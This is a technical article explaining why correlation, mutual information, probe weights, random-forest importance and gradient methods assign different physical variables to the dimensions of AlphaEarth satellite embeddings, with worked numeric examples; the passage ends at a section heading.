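# Matching embedding dimensions to physical variables: do different methods agree?

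## What does it mean to say that a dimension encodes a physical variable?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model produces for one input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a patch of land seen by satellite. Each position in the list is a dimension. Other models can work from this short list instead of the raw data, and in satellite work embeddings have become products in their own right. The survey chapter *Earth Embeddings* (2026) uses the term for reusable vector representations of locations, image patches and pixels. The drawback is that the dimensions have no labels, only positions, whereas the bands of a satellite image are labelled by the light they record, such as red or near-infrared.

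Researchers try to match embedding dimensions to physical variables, meaning quantities measured independently of the embedding, such as elevation or annual precipitation. They use correlations, regression, random forests and gradients, and these methods often match the same dimension to different variables. How much this disagreement matters depends on what we mean by saying that a dimension encodes a variable.

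### The AlphaEarth embedding

Much of this work concerns AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) built at Google and Google DeepMind. It gives every 10-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface one embedding per calendar year, starting in 2017. Each embedding has 64 dimensions, which Google labels A00 to A63.

Brown and colleagues divide their data sources into inputs and targets. The inputs are optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, radar images from Sentinel-1, and optical and thermal images from Landsat 8 and 9. The targets are those same images plus elevation, canopy heights from a laser instrument on the International Space Station, land-cover maps, text about places and species, and monthly precipitation, air temperature, dew point and surface pressure from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather over land. During training, an encoder condensed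 the images of a place into 64 numbers per pixel. A small decoder for each gridded source then used those numbers, a date and some details of the sensor to estimate what that source had recorded there. Training adjusted the encoder and decoders together to reduce the errors in these estimates. Google ran only the encoder to make the public dataset.

So the model takes in no rainfall figures, elevations or map coordinates when it produces an embedding. Descriptions of AlphaEarth are often unclear about this. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moroccan farmland, lists laser and climate data among the inputs at that stage. Brown and colleagues list both as targets only, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) likewise states that the released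 embeddings come from Sentinel and Landsat imagery alone. A57 therefore cannot be a rainfall input that passed through the model unchanged. Any information about rainfall in the embedding comes from what optical, thermal and radar sensors record of the land.

Each of the 64 numbers is unitless and lies between −1 and 1. Every embedding has unit length, so the squares of its 64 values add up to 1 and each pixel is a point on the surface of a sphere in 64-dimensional space. The root-mean-square of the values in an embedding is therefore always 1/8, or 0.125, and a pixel with an unusually large value in one dimension must have smaller values in others.

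Nobody designed a meaning for any of these positions. The training objective of Brown and colleagues is a weighted sum of four terms:

- a reconstruction term, the decoders' error, with weight 1;
- a uniformity term, with weight 0.05, which pushes the embeddings of different places towards right angles and so spreads them over the sphere;
- a consistency term, with weight 0.02, which pulls together the embeddings that the model gives one place from complete and from incomplete imagery;
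- a text term, which pulls a place's embedding towards that of a text about it.

The decoders receive all 64 numbers at once, and the other terms of the objective compare whole embeddings. No term ties a particular dimension to rainfall or anything else, and a rotated set of axes would satisfy the objective equally well. Google warns users of the dataset that the bands "are not independently interpretable" and belong together as one coordinate. Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* suggests thinking of the bands as similar to the output of principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many bands into a few components. The comparison only partly holds, because principal components are ranked by how much variance each one captures, whereas the embedding's bands, A00 to A63, have no such ranking.

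### From scores to labels

To name dimensions after the fact, a researcher needs to measure how strongly each dimension relates to each physical variable. One way is to train a probe, a separate model that predicts a variable from the embedding, while keeping the embedding fixed. Researchers usually score a probe by R², the share of the variable's variance that it predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse than that. Another way is to compute the correlation between each dimension and each variable directly, without a probe.

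Either way, the result is a score matrix, a table with one row per dimension and one column per variable. A dimension's assignment, or label, is usually the variable with the highest score in its row. Here is an invented matrix for three dimensions, with scores from 0 (unrelated) to 1.

| | Precipitation | Elevation | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| D2 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
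| D3 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Labeling each row by its largest value makes D1 and D2 precipitation dimensions and D3 an elevation dimension, but the evidence for these labels differs greatly. Precipitation leads clearly for D1. For D2 it leads air temperature by only 0.02, and a slightly different sample of places could make D2 a temperature dimension. D3 is hardly related to any of the three variables, and gets a label only because some value in its row has to be the largest. In the elevation column, the largest value is D1's 0.35, even though D3 has the elevation label. Air temperature labels no dimension, despite its 0.64 with D2.

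In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, Rahman (2026) scored the 64 AlphaEarth dimensions against 26 variables across the contiguous United States, which gives a matrix of 1,664 cells for each method. Rahman took labels along the rows.

### Three claims behind one verb

Papers in this field say "encodes" for at least three different things.

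**Predictability** means that a probe can predict the variable from all of an embedding's dimensions together. In *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals*, Mocharla and Patel (2026) took satellite image models trained without labels, kept them fixed, and tested whether their embeddings predict temperature, precipitation, solar radiation, surface pressure and soil water. The values for these five variables came from ERA5, a global reanalysis that combines weather models with observations. For each model, they trained a linear probe (ridge regression) and a small neural network on about 50,000 images and scored both on held-out images.

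The results varied widely between models. TerraMind reached an average R² of 0.64 with the linear probe and 0.65 with the network. PrithviV2 reached 0.38 and 0.62, so a linear probe misses much of the weather information in its embedding. Three other models shared the same architecture and training images and differed only in training method. The one trained with DINO scored 0.50 and 0.68, while the one trained with MAE scored −0.43 and −0.18. Mocharla and Patel also retrained the probes for these three models on randomly shuffled weather values, to check that the probes were not just memorising. The gap between the scores on true and shuffled values was large for DINO and small for the other two.

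This is good evidence that some satellite embeddings carry weather information, even though none of the three matched models had weather data in its training objective. It doesn't show what any single dimension encodes, because each R² is for a whole embedding, averaged over five variables, with no separate result for individual dimensions such as dimension 12. Mocharla and Patel call their analysis "associative rather than causal", and they did not test AlphaEarth.

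Precipitation, temperature and elevation were among AlphaEarth's training targets, so a probe that recovers them mostly confirms that the training worked. Variables that were not targets are a harder test. For two of these, Brown and colleagues fitted simple models to the embeddings and report an R² of 0.72 for surface emissivity and 0.58 for evapotranspiration.

**Covariation** is the claim that a single dimension's value rises or falls with the variable from place to place. For example, El Moussaoui and colleagues report that A49 has a Spearman correlation of 0.72 to 0.73 with NDVI, a greenness index computed from red and near-infrared light. (Spearman correlation compares the ranks of two quantities and runs from −1 to 1.) A dimension can covary with more than one variable, and the relationship need not be simple. In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) applied methods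 that neuroscientists use to find out what a neuron responds to. They studied AlphaEarth embeddings from 100 places in the United Kingdom. Their feature 47 is positive over water and along the northern edges of woods, but negative along the southern edges, so the label "water" would be accurate but incomplete.

**Use** means that a model's output for the variable depends on the dimension. The model may be AlphaEarth itself, whose precipitation decoder might rely on A57, or a later model trained on the embeddings. Testing for use requires changing or removing something, such as the dimension itself, and measuring the effect on the output. *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?* (Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues, 2026) did this for land cover in more than 130,000 runs. Each run trained a classifier to separate one class, such as cropland, from all others, ranked the 64 dimensions by their importance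 to that classifier, and then retrained it on the top-ranked dimension alone, the top two, and so on up to 30. Depending on the class, between 2 and 12 dimensions were enough to reach 98% of the performance with all 64.

That shows how much information is enough for a classifier, but it does not show that the discarded dimensions are empty, since several dimensions may carry the same information. It also applies only to later classifiers, not to AlphaEarth's own decoders. Brown and colleagues released the embedding layers, their evaluation data and the training locations. With those materials, outside researchers can test how a dimension is used only in their own models.

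One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose two dimensions can each be high or low, and a place is wet when they match and dry when they differ. If the four combinations are equally common, each dimension is high in half the wet places and half the dry ones. Neither dimension covaries with wetness, yet the pair predicts it perfectly (a linear probe would miss this, but a more flexible one would find it). It is also common for a dimension to track rainfall closely while a later model does not use it, because another dimension already supplies the same information. *Detecting Weather Fronts from Satellite Observations* (2026) is designed to test prediction and use separately. One analysis tests which ERA5 fields a probe can predict from a fixed satellite encoder. Another removes groups of ERA5 variables from a model that takes them as inputs and measures how its performance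 changes.

### Why researchers want labels

One reason to label dimensions is to check a model against known science. Benson and colleagues argue that scientists and decision makers must understand what a model has learned before they can trust its predictions. They give the example of a dimension that is associated with deciduous forest in the region where a mapmaker has training data, but with irrigated cropland elsewhere. A forest map built on that dimension will mark the crops as forest, and a check that only measures how far the new pixels lie from the training pixels can miss the error. A label would expose the problem only if someone had tested it in both regions.

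Labels may also make it quicker to choose dimensions for a task. If a few dimensions are enough, as Benavides-Martínez and colleagues found for land cover, the task needs less storage and computation. Physical labels are optional for this purpose, since someone mapping mangroves can keep the dimensions that help without knowing what they represent.

The most demanding purpose is turning embeddings into text. Rahman built a question-answering system that gives a language model a written profile of a location. The system looks up the location's embedding and uses a table of labels to interpret each dimension whose correlation with some variable exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. A high value in A57, for example, becomes a statement that the place has a wet climate. This uses a correlation across a whole country to infer conditions at one location, which is a stronger assumption than the correlation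 alone supports. The profile also includes the location's measured variables, so a sensible answer about rainfall does not show that the A57 label contributed to it.

### Can the dimensions have physical meanings at all?

Published guidance disagrees about whether individual dimensions have physical meaning. Buncher, in *The Most Useful Information with No Meaning*, a guide from the University of Illinois, holds that there is "no way to assign any kind of physical meaning" to the dimensions, because each one mixes quantities as different as temperature and elevation. Rahman holds that individual dimensions map onto specific land surface properties, and compiled a dictionary that lists each dimension's main variable and the strength of the relationship.

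Some of this conflict is about wording. Buncher examines the first three dimensions over Urbana, Illinois, and finds that the first and third are high in the city and low in the countryside, while the second does the opposite. Buncher concludes that each dimension is "sensitive to different features of the land". That is covariation, which is what Rahman's correlations measure. But Buncher and Google deny that a dimension measures something in the way that a red band measures red light, and judging by the training objective, they are right.

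There is still disagreement over whether a dimension can be named after a single variable. Rahman's dictionary offers a way to test this because it gives three labels for each dimension, one from each of three methods. If "A57 is precipitation" described a plain property of A57, its three labels should match, and so should those of the other 63 dimensions, but none of the 64 dimensions has the same label from all three methods.

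## What does each method measure?

The three labels that Rahman compiled for each AlphaEarth dimension come from three different calculations. The first is a rank correlation between the dimension and a variable. The second is the accuracy that a random forest loses when an analyst shuffles the dimension's values, and the third is the slope of a neural network's output along the dimension. Each calculation fills a matrix of 64 rows by 26 columns, but the scores measure different quantities, so a dimension can score high on one and zero on another even when both are calculated correctly.

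The scores fall into two groups. A single-dimension score uses one dimension and one variable and ignores the other 63 dimensions. A joint-model score comes from a probe that takes all the dimensions as inputs. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software package for such scores, makes a related distinction between marginal and conditional association. Marginal association is the link between an input and a target on their own, while conditional association is what the input adds to a prediction when the other inputs are already available. These two kinds of association match the two groups only roughly, because some joint-model scores measure neither kind cleanly.

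In the formulas below, z is the value of a dimension (zⱼ for dimension j), y is the physical variable, f is a probe, and n is the number of places in the sample.

### Correlation and mutual information

Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line:

r = Σ(z − z̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(z − z̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The sums run over the places in the sample, and z̄ and ȳ are the means. The numerator is positive when places with above-average z tend to have above-average y. Dividing by the spread of both quantities keeps r between −1 and 1 and removes the units, so r is the same for rainfall in millimetres or inches. The square of r is the R² of the best straight-line prediction of y from that one dimension.

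Spearman correlation (ρ) applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. The smallest value of z becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on, with tied values sharing their average rank. The values of y are ranked in the same way.

Suppose z is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at five places, and y is 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Both sets of ranks run from 1 to 5 in the same order, so ρ is exactly 1. The Pearson correlation is only 20,988 divided by 27,626, or 0.76, because y grows tenfold at each step instead of by a constant amount. The best-fitting straight line explains only 58% of the variance in y, even though z determines y exactly.

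Papers on AlphaEarth often call Spearman correlation a linear method, and the example shows why that is wrong. Spearman measures how close a relationship is to monotonic, meaning that y only rises, or only falls, as z rises, whether or not it follows a straight line. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) lists it as "linear (Spearman correlation)" when summarising Rahman's study. Rahman's own paper, *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, is inconsistent. It justifies choosing Spearman over Pearson because Spearman does not assume linearity, and in one place it correctly describes the score as a measure of monotonic trends, but elsewhere it refers to "linear associations" and a "dominant linear trend". El Moussaoui and colleagues use the term "monotonic" correctly.

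Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the values, so bending a rising relationship doesn't change ρ as long as the relationship keeps rising. A curve can keep ρ from detecting a relationship only if it switches between rising and falling. Calling Spearman linear therefore matters when researchers try to explain why it disagrees with a random forest, because they could wrongly attribute the disagreement to any curved relationship.

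Pearson and Spearman correlations can both be 0 even when z determines y completely. Suppose z is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and y is z², so y is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The mean of z is 0 and the mean of y is 2, so the products in the Pearson numerator are −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4, which add up to 0. Spearman uses ranks, and the ranks of y (4.5, 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4.5) cancel in the same way. Real landscapes contain similar but usually less exact patterns, for instance where tree cover is densest at middle elevations and thins out above and below.

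Only the size of ρ can distinguish a strong relationship from a trivial one in these scores. Statistical significance doesn't help because Rahman computed the correlations on a random subsample of one million, and at that size every nonzero correlation had a p-value below 0.001.

Mutual information avoids the problem of curves that turn round. It compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if z and y were unrelated:

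I(z; y) = Σ p(z, y) · ln[ p(z, y) / (p(z) · p(y)) ]

Here p(z, y) is the probability of the pair, p(z) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value on its own, and the sum runs over all pairs. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. In the example with y = z², two of the five places have a y of 4, so the probability that y is 4 is 2/5 if we don't know z. Knowing that z is 2 raises the probability to 1, which is 2.5 times as high, and the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. The ratio is also 2.5 for z = −2, −1 and 1. For z = 0 the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.61. The average of the logarithms over the five places is 1.05.

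That result is in nats because the logarithm is natural; a base-two logarithm would give bits. *Estimating Mutual Information* notes that the score is zero if and only if the two quantities are strictly independent, whereas either correlation can be zero even when the quantities are dependent. The score has no sign, so it cannot show whether rainfall rises or falls with a dimension, and it can exceed 1. For two normally distributed quantities with a straight-line relationship and correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83.

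A correlation can be calculated directly from the data, but mutual information requires an estimate of the probabilities, and the result depends on how they are estimated. The simplest approach sorts the values into bins and counts how many fall in each. *Estimating Mutual Information* uses distances between neighbouring points instead. More recent work trains neural networks, but Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* that such estimates can overfit a finite dataset. These researchers use held-out data to choose the stage of training at which to take the estimate. Two analysts can therefore report different values for the same data, so a study that uses mutual information should name its estimator.

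### Mutual information in a model of quasars

Astronomers have used mutual information to interpret an embedding much like those in satellite work. In *QUEST*, Guarneri, Schindler and colleagues (2025) trained a variational autoencoder on the spectra of 18,221 quasars, which are very bright objects powered by black holes drawing in matter. The model's encoder condenses each spectrum to 11 numbers, called latent dimensions and labelled LD1 to LD11, and its decoder turns them back into a spectrum. A term in the training objective encourages the latent dimensions to be uncorrelated, so this model is a reasonable place to look for an embedding with one property per dimension.

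Guarneri and colleagues had the decoder, which outside researchers lack for AlphaEarth, so they could first test what each dimension does. They set all dimensions to zero, moved one at a time from its 1st to its 99th percentile, and decoded the results. Each dimension changed a combination of spectral features. LD2, for example, affected both the strength of emission lines and the light from iron.

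They then estimated the mutual information between each latent dimension and a set of catalogued physical properties, such as black hole mass and redshift. Their estimator fits a mixture of bell-shaped curves to the joint distribution and repeats the fit on resampled data to get an uncertainty. Most latent dimensions turned out to be related to several properties:

- LD5 was strongly related to total luminosity, black hole mass, the luminosity of the continuum (the smooth part of the spectrum) and absolute magnitude.
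- LD1, LD2 and LD6 were related to properties of the emission lines.
- Most dimensions were related to redshift and to the slope of the continuum, LD11 particularly so.
- LD3 and LD9 had so little to do with any property that Guarneri and colleagues left them out of the results.

Labelling LD5 with whichever of its four properties scored highest would hide the other three. Guarneri and colleagues also think LD5's relationships with these properties probably reflect which quasars the survey selected. A survey tends to pick up only the brightest of the distant objects, so distance and luminosity are more strongly correlated in the catalogue than in the universe. Mutual information is sensitive to any dependence, including dependence that comes from the choice of sample.

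### Weights in a linear probe

Single-dimension scores cannot detect information that several dimensions hold between them. For that, researchers fit a probe to all the dimensions at once. The simplest is a linear probe, which predicts y as

ŷ = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₆₄z₆₄

The weight βⱼ is the change in the prediction when dimension j rises by one unit and the other dimensions stay the same. Its sign gives the direction of the effect. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

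Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

The first sum is the prediction error over all places. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the analyst sets its strength with λ. Lasso regression replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, λ Σ |βⱼ|.

This small change strongly affects which dimensions appear to matter. When the dimensions are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, the weights have simple formulas. For dimension j, let S be Σzⱼ² and C be Σzⱼy. Without a penalty, the weight is C/S. Ridge makes it C/(S + λ), which shrinks every weight but makes none of them zero. Lasso moves C towards zero by λ/2 and then divides by S, and if C is within λ/2 of zero, the weight is exactly zero. For example, suppose S = 100, λ = 20 and two dimensions have C values of 60 and 5. Ridge gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.04, and lasso gives them 0.5 and 0.

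Researchers who study language models have long used such weights to match single neurons to linguistic properties. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) review this work in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. They report that the lasso penalty concentrates weight on a few specialised neurons, while the ridge penalty spreads weight over groups of neurons that carry a property together. The elastic net combines both penalties. The choice of penalty affects the ranking, so a finding that "few dimensions encode elevation" may partly reflect the use of lasso.

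A linear probe can show how much information the whole embedding holds about a variable, through its R², or label individual dimensions, through its weights. El Moussaoui and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to AlphaEarth embeddings and used them only for the first purpose. They included a linear probe because a property it can recover must be easy to read from the embedding, whereas a random forest might have to piece the property together. They condensed the 36 monthly values of each satellite quantity into eight summaries, such as the mean, the minimum and the timing of the peak, which gave them 272 targets. "Greenness" was therefore several columns in their score matrix, and a dimension might follow its yearly mean but not the timing of its peak.

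Linear weights, like Pearson correlation, can miss nonlinear relationships. In the example with y = z², the best weight is 0. The weights also depend on the spread of each dimension, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend putting all neurons on a common scale before fitting any probe.

### Importance in a random forest

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it can capture curved relationships and combinations of dimensions. Each tree splits the places into smaller and smaller groups with questions such as "is A57 above 0.1?", then predicts the mean of y in the group where a new place falls. The trees differ because each uses its own random resample of the data.

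A forest has no weights to read off, so researchers measure how much it depends on a dimension in other ways. The best known is permutation importance:

1. Fit the forest and measure its prediction error on a set of places.
2. Shuffle the values of dimension j among those places, and leave y and the other dimensions as they are.
3. Run the same forest on the altered data, without refitting it, and measure the error again.
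4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat the shuffle a few times and average the results.

As a formula, with L for the loss (such as the squared error) and z̃ⱼ for the shuffled values:

PIⱼ = mean L(y, f(z̃ⱼ, other dimensions)) − mean L(y, f(z))

Rahman trained 26 forests, one per variable, each with all 64 dimensions as inputs, and computed permutation importance on 100,000 samples. Each forest fills one column of the score matrix, but a dimension's label comes from its row. Choosing a label therefore means comparing scores that come from 26 separate forests and may be on different scales. *Mini-JEPA Foundation Model Fleet Enables Agentic Hydrologic Intelligence* (2026) applied the same two methods, Spearman correlation and forest permutation importance, to a set of specialised models that also produce 64-dimensional embeddings.

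The size of the score is easiest to understand for a linear model fitted by least squares. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that the expected total increase in squared error for such a model is 2βⱼ² Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)², an average of 2βⱼ² times the dimension's variance per place. The factor of 2 appears because shuffling replaces each place's value with a randomly chosen one, and the average squared difference between two randomly chosen values is twice the variance. So a dimension scores high if its weight is large, its values vary a lot, or both.

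Permutation importance can detect a dimension that no correlation would find. When two dimensions predict wetness only as a pair, as in the earlier example, shuffling either one ruins the predictions of a good model. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a dimension is informative on its own. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) prove this with a similar example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, and also show that a score of zero doesn't prove independence. For the second point, they use an input that determines how widely y scatters but has no effect on its average. A model trained on squared error predicts averages, so the best possible model ignores that input and its importance is zero. Permutation importance would likewise miss a dimension that marks places with erratic rainfall rather than high rainfall, but mutual information would detect it.

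Shuffling also creates embeddings that no real place has. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) object in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the model must then extrapolate, which matters most when dimensions are correlated. AlphaEarth embeddings have this problem even without correlation, because they have unit length, and replacing one value with another place's value generally changes that length. One remedy, conditional permutation, draws the replacement from values that are plausible given the other dimensions.

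*MDA for random forests (2021)* finds that the exact definition of permutation importance varies across the literature and software. The Python library scikit-learn shuffles a variable's values in a test set and compares the whole forest's error before and after. The original method shuffles the values separately for each tree, using only the places missing from that tree's resample, and then averages the trees' error increases. The R package randomForest also normalises the result. Readers cannot reproduce a study's scores if it reports only "random forest importance".

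**Impurity importance** comes from the training of the forest and needs no shuffling. In regression, the impurity of a group of places is the variance of y within it, and each split in a tree aims to reduce it. Suppose a group has a variance of 40, and a split on A57 produces two equal halves with variances of 10 and 20. The average falls to 15, so the split has reduced the impurity by 25. If a fifth of all places reached that group, A57 earns 25 × 1/5 = 5. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) defines the importance of an input as the sum of these weighted reductions over all splits that use it, averaged over the trees:

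Imp(j) = (1/M) Σ over trees Σ over splits on j of (share of places at the split) × (reduction in impurity)

where M is the number of trees. The score costs nothing extra to compute, but part of it can be noise, because a split on a useless dimension still reduces the impurity a little by chance. It also favours inputs that take many different values, since they offer more places to split. This second bias should matter less for AlphaEarth, as Google distributes every dimension in the same 8-bit format, with at most 256 levels.

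Permutation importance corrects some of these faults but keeps others. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out that it tests the same trees that the impurity rule built. If the rule never selected a dimension, shuffling that dimension changes nothing, so its permutation importance is zero even if the dimension is informative.

**Drop-and-refit importance** removes the dimension altogether. The analyst fits the probe with all the dimensions, fits it again without dimension j, and compares the errors:

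DRⱼ = mean L(y, f without j) − mean L(y, f)

Burk and colleagues call the drop-and-refit score leave-one-covariate-out. Of all the joint-model scores, it comes closest to conditional association, because the refitted model can recover the lost information from other dimensions. A dimension with a near-copy among the other 63 will therefore score close to zero. Drop-and-refit also takes more computation. Rahman's 26 forests were enough for permutation importance, but drop-and-refit would need another 1,664, one for each cell of the matrix.

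Permutation importance describes one fitted model, whereas drop-and-refit compares two models, so it describes what a learning method can achieve with and without the dimension. Burk and colleagues recommend repeating either method because the shuffles, the data splits and often the training are random. In their view, neither method shows that the dimension has a causal effect on the target.

### Gradients

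A neural network offers another route, because its output changes smoothly with its inputs. The gradient ∂f/∂zⱼ is the slope of the output along dimension j, that is, the change in predicted rainfall per unit change in the dimension, for a very small change at one particular place. Gradient importance averages the size of this slope over the sample:

Gⱼ = (1/n) Σ |∂f/∂zⱼ|

The absolute value prevents slopes in opposite directions from cancelling. If a network has learned y = z² perfectly, its slope is 2z, which is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 at the five places. The plain average of these slopes is 0, like the two correlations, but the average of their absolute values is 2.4. The score detects the relationship but not its direction.

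Rahman computed gradient importance from a single network that predicts all 26 variables, averaging over 200,000 samples and then rescaling the scores for each variable. These scores could not have come from a random forest, because its output changes in steps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. So the gradient and permutation labels in Rahman's dictionary differ in both the formula and the underlying model.

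A slope is a change per unit, and one unit may be an enormous step for one dimension and a small one for another. Take a probe f = 10·z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and have standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The gradient is 10 for z₁ and 1 for z₂, so gradient importance ranks z₁ ten times as high. But z₁ hardly varies. A typical change in z₁, one standard deviation, moves the output by 0.1, and a typical change in z₂ moves it by 1. Measured by what happens in the data, z₂ matters ten times as much. Here are the other scores for the same probe, when y is exactly equal to f:

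| Score | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, which here is also the linear weight | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient × standard deviation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Drop-and-refit importance (squared error) | 0.01 | 1 |

Only the raw gradient ranks z₁ above z₂. The two importance scores are a hundred times higher for z₂ than for z₁ because they use squared error, which squares the ratio between the two dimensions' effects. Permutation gives twice the value of drop-and-refit because shuffling gives the model wrong values, whereas dropping a dimension leaves the model to predict from the average. Multiplying each gradient by the standard deviation of its dimension, or standardising the dimensions before training, makes the gradient ranking agree with the other two.

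**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the value of the dimension, zⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classifies the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, and this product as a measure of attribution, which is how much of the present output is due to the input. For a linear model without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the prediction. For other models, they add up only approximately to f(z) − f(0), the prediction minus what the model would predict if every input were zero.

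The approximation can be poor. For f = z² at z = 2, the slope is 4 and the slope times z is 8, but f(2) differs from f(0) by only 4. The estimate is too large because f is steeper at z = 2 than it is between 0 and 2.

**Integrated gradients**, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, corrects this by averaging the slope along the whole path. The analyst chooses a baseline z′, a reference input to compare with, and the score is

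IGⱼ = (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zⱼ at z′ + α(z − z′) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope averages 2 along this line, and 2 × 2 = 4 is the difference in output. In general, the scores of all dimensions add up to f(z) − f(z′), a property called completeness. The method also helps when a network's response has levelled off, so that the slope at the input is almost zero even though the dimension had a strong influence earlier along the line.

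The choice of baseline changes the question an attribution method answers. Higgs and colleagues describe a study by Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the method highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the average climate of 1850–1880 as the baseline, it highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, because the question was now why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that studies should report them.

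Choosing a baseline is harder than usual with AlphaEarth because every embedding has unit length. An all-zero embedding therefore cannot exist, and the average embedding is not valid either, since the average of different points on a sphere lies inside it. Even if the baseline is a real place, the straight line to another place passes through the inside of the sphere, where the probe had no training examples. An analyst can still calculate integrated gradients along this line, but part of each score then comes from the probe's behaviour on impossible inputs.

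Both attribution scores apply to one place at a time. To fill a score matrix, the analyst has to average them over many places, usually as absolute values, which removes the sign. Higgs and colleagues show that removing the sign can hide disagreement between scores. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations used as a simple model of chaos, and used the equations to calculate what each kind of score should be. With the signs kept, plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with the group of scores that includes gradient times input (−0.08 to 0.02). With the signs removed, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. Each kind of score agreed best with the reference calculated from its own definition, so the low correlations reflect a real difference in what the scores measure.

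### Why attention weights name no variable

Rahman's network is a transformer that turns each of the 64 dimensions into a vector of 128 numbers. Every layer updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all 64, and the proportions in the mixture are called attention weights. Rahman averaged the last layer's attention weights over 200,000 samples to get a 64 × 64 matrix, in which A16 has a large weight in the mixtures for most other dimensions.

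The rows and columns of the attention matrix are both embedding dimensions, so it has no column for a variable such as rainfall or elevation that could supply a label. The analyst can't split the matrix by variable afterwards either, because the network averages its 64 vectors into one and predicts all 26 variables from that, using the same attention weights for every variable. The labels in the dictionary come from the network's gradients instead. Rahman suggests that A16 may carry general geographic or climatic context. The attention weights are consistent with that, but they would look the same if A16 were useful for a different reason.

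Language researchers have long disputed whether attention weights measure importance. *Attention is not Explanation (2019)* compared the attention that text classifiers give to each word with two other scores, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room (2020)*, attention was often uncorrelated with gradient scores, and completely different attention weights could often lead to the same prediction. Other researchers replied that this does not make attention useless as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can be trusted. Even if they are right, a trustworthy attention weight would show that A16 matters to the network, but not which variable it stands for.

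### The scores compared

In the table, "sign" means that the score shows whether the variable rises or falls with the dimension.

| Score | Question | Considers other dimensions? | Keeps the sign? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely do the dimension and the variable follow a straight line? | No | Yes | Curves, in part or entirely; information held jointly with other dimensions |
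| Spearman correlation | How consistently does one rise or fall with the other? | No | Yes | Relationships that turn round; joint information |
| Mutual information | How much does knowing one reduce uncertainty about the other? | No | No | Direction and shape; joint information |
| Ridge or lasso weight | How much does a linear prediction change per unit of the dimension, with the others fixed? | Yes | Yes | Curves that turn round; combinations; differences in spread, unless standardised |
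| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does this fitted model lose when the dimension is shuffled? | Yes | No | Anything the model did not learn or use |
| Impurity importance | How much did splits on the dimension reduce the variance during training? | Yes | No | Dimensions that the trees passed over; the difference between signal and chance |
| Drop-and-refit importance | How much accuracy is lost if the model has to do without the dimension? | Yes | No | Information that other dimensions also carry |
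| Mean absolute gradient | How steeply does the output change with the dimension, on average? | Yes | No | How much the dimension actually varies; effects that have levelled off |
| Gradient times input | How much does the dimension contribute to this output, compared with an input of zero? | Yes | For single places; lost when averaging absolute values | Changes in slope between zero and the input |
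| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from a chosen baseline is due to the dimension? | Yes | For single places; lost when averaging absolute values | Influence that a different baseline would reveal |

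## What happened when three methods were applied to the same satellite embedding?

Rahman's *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (February 2026) applied Spearman correlation, forest permutation importance and transformer gradients to the same embedding, variables and study area, so the three sets of labels are directly comparable. Spearman and the forests gave the same label to 11 of the 64 dimensions. No dimension got the same label from all three methods.

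### The data

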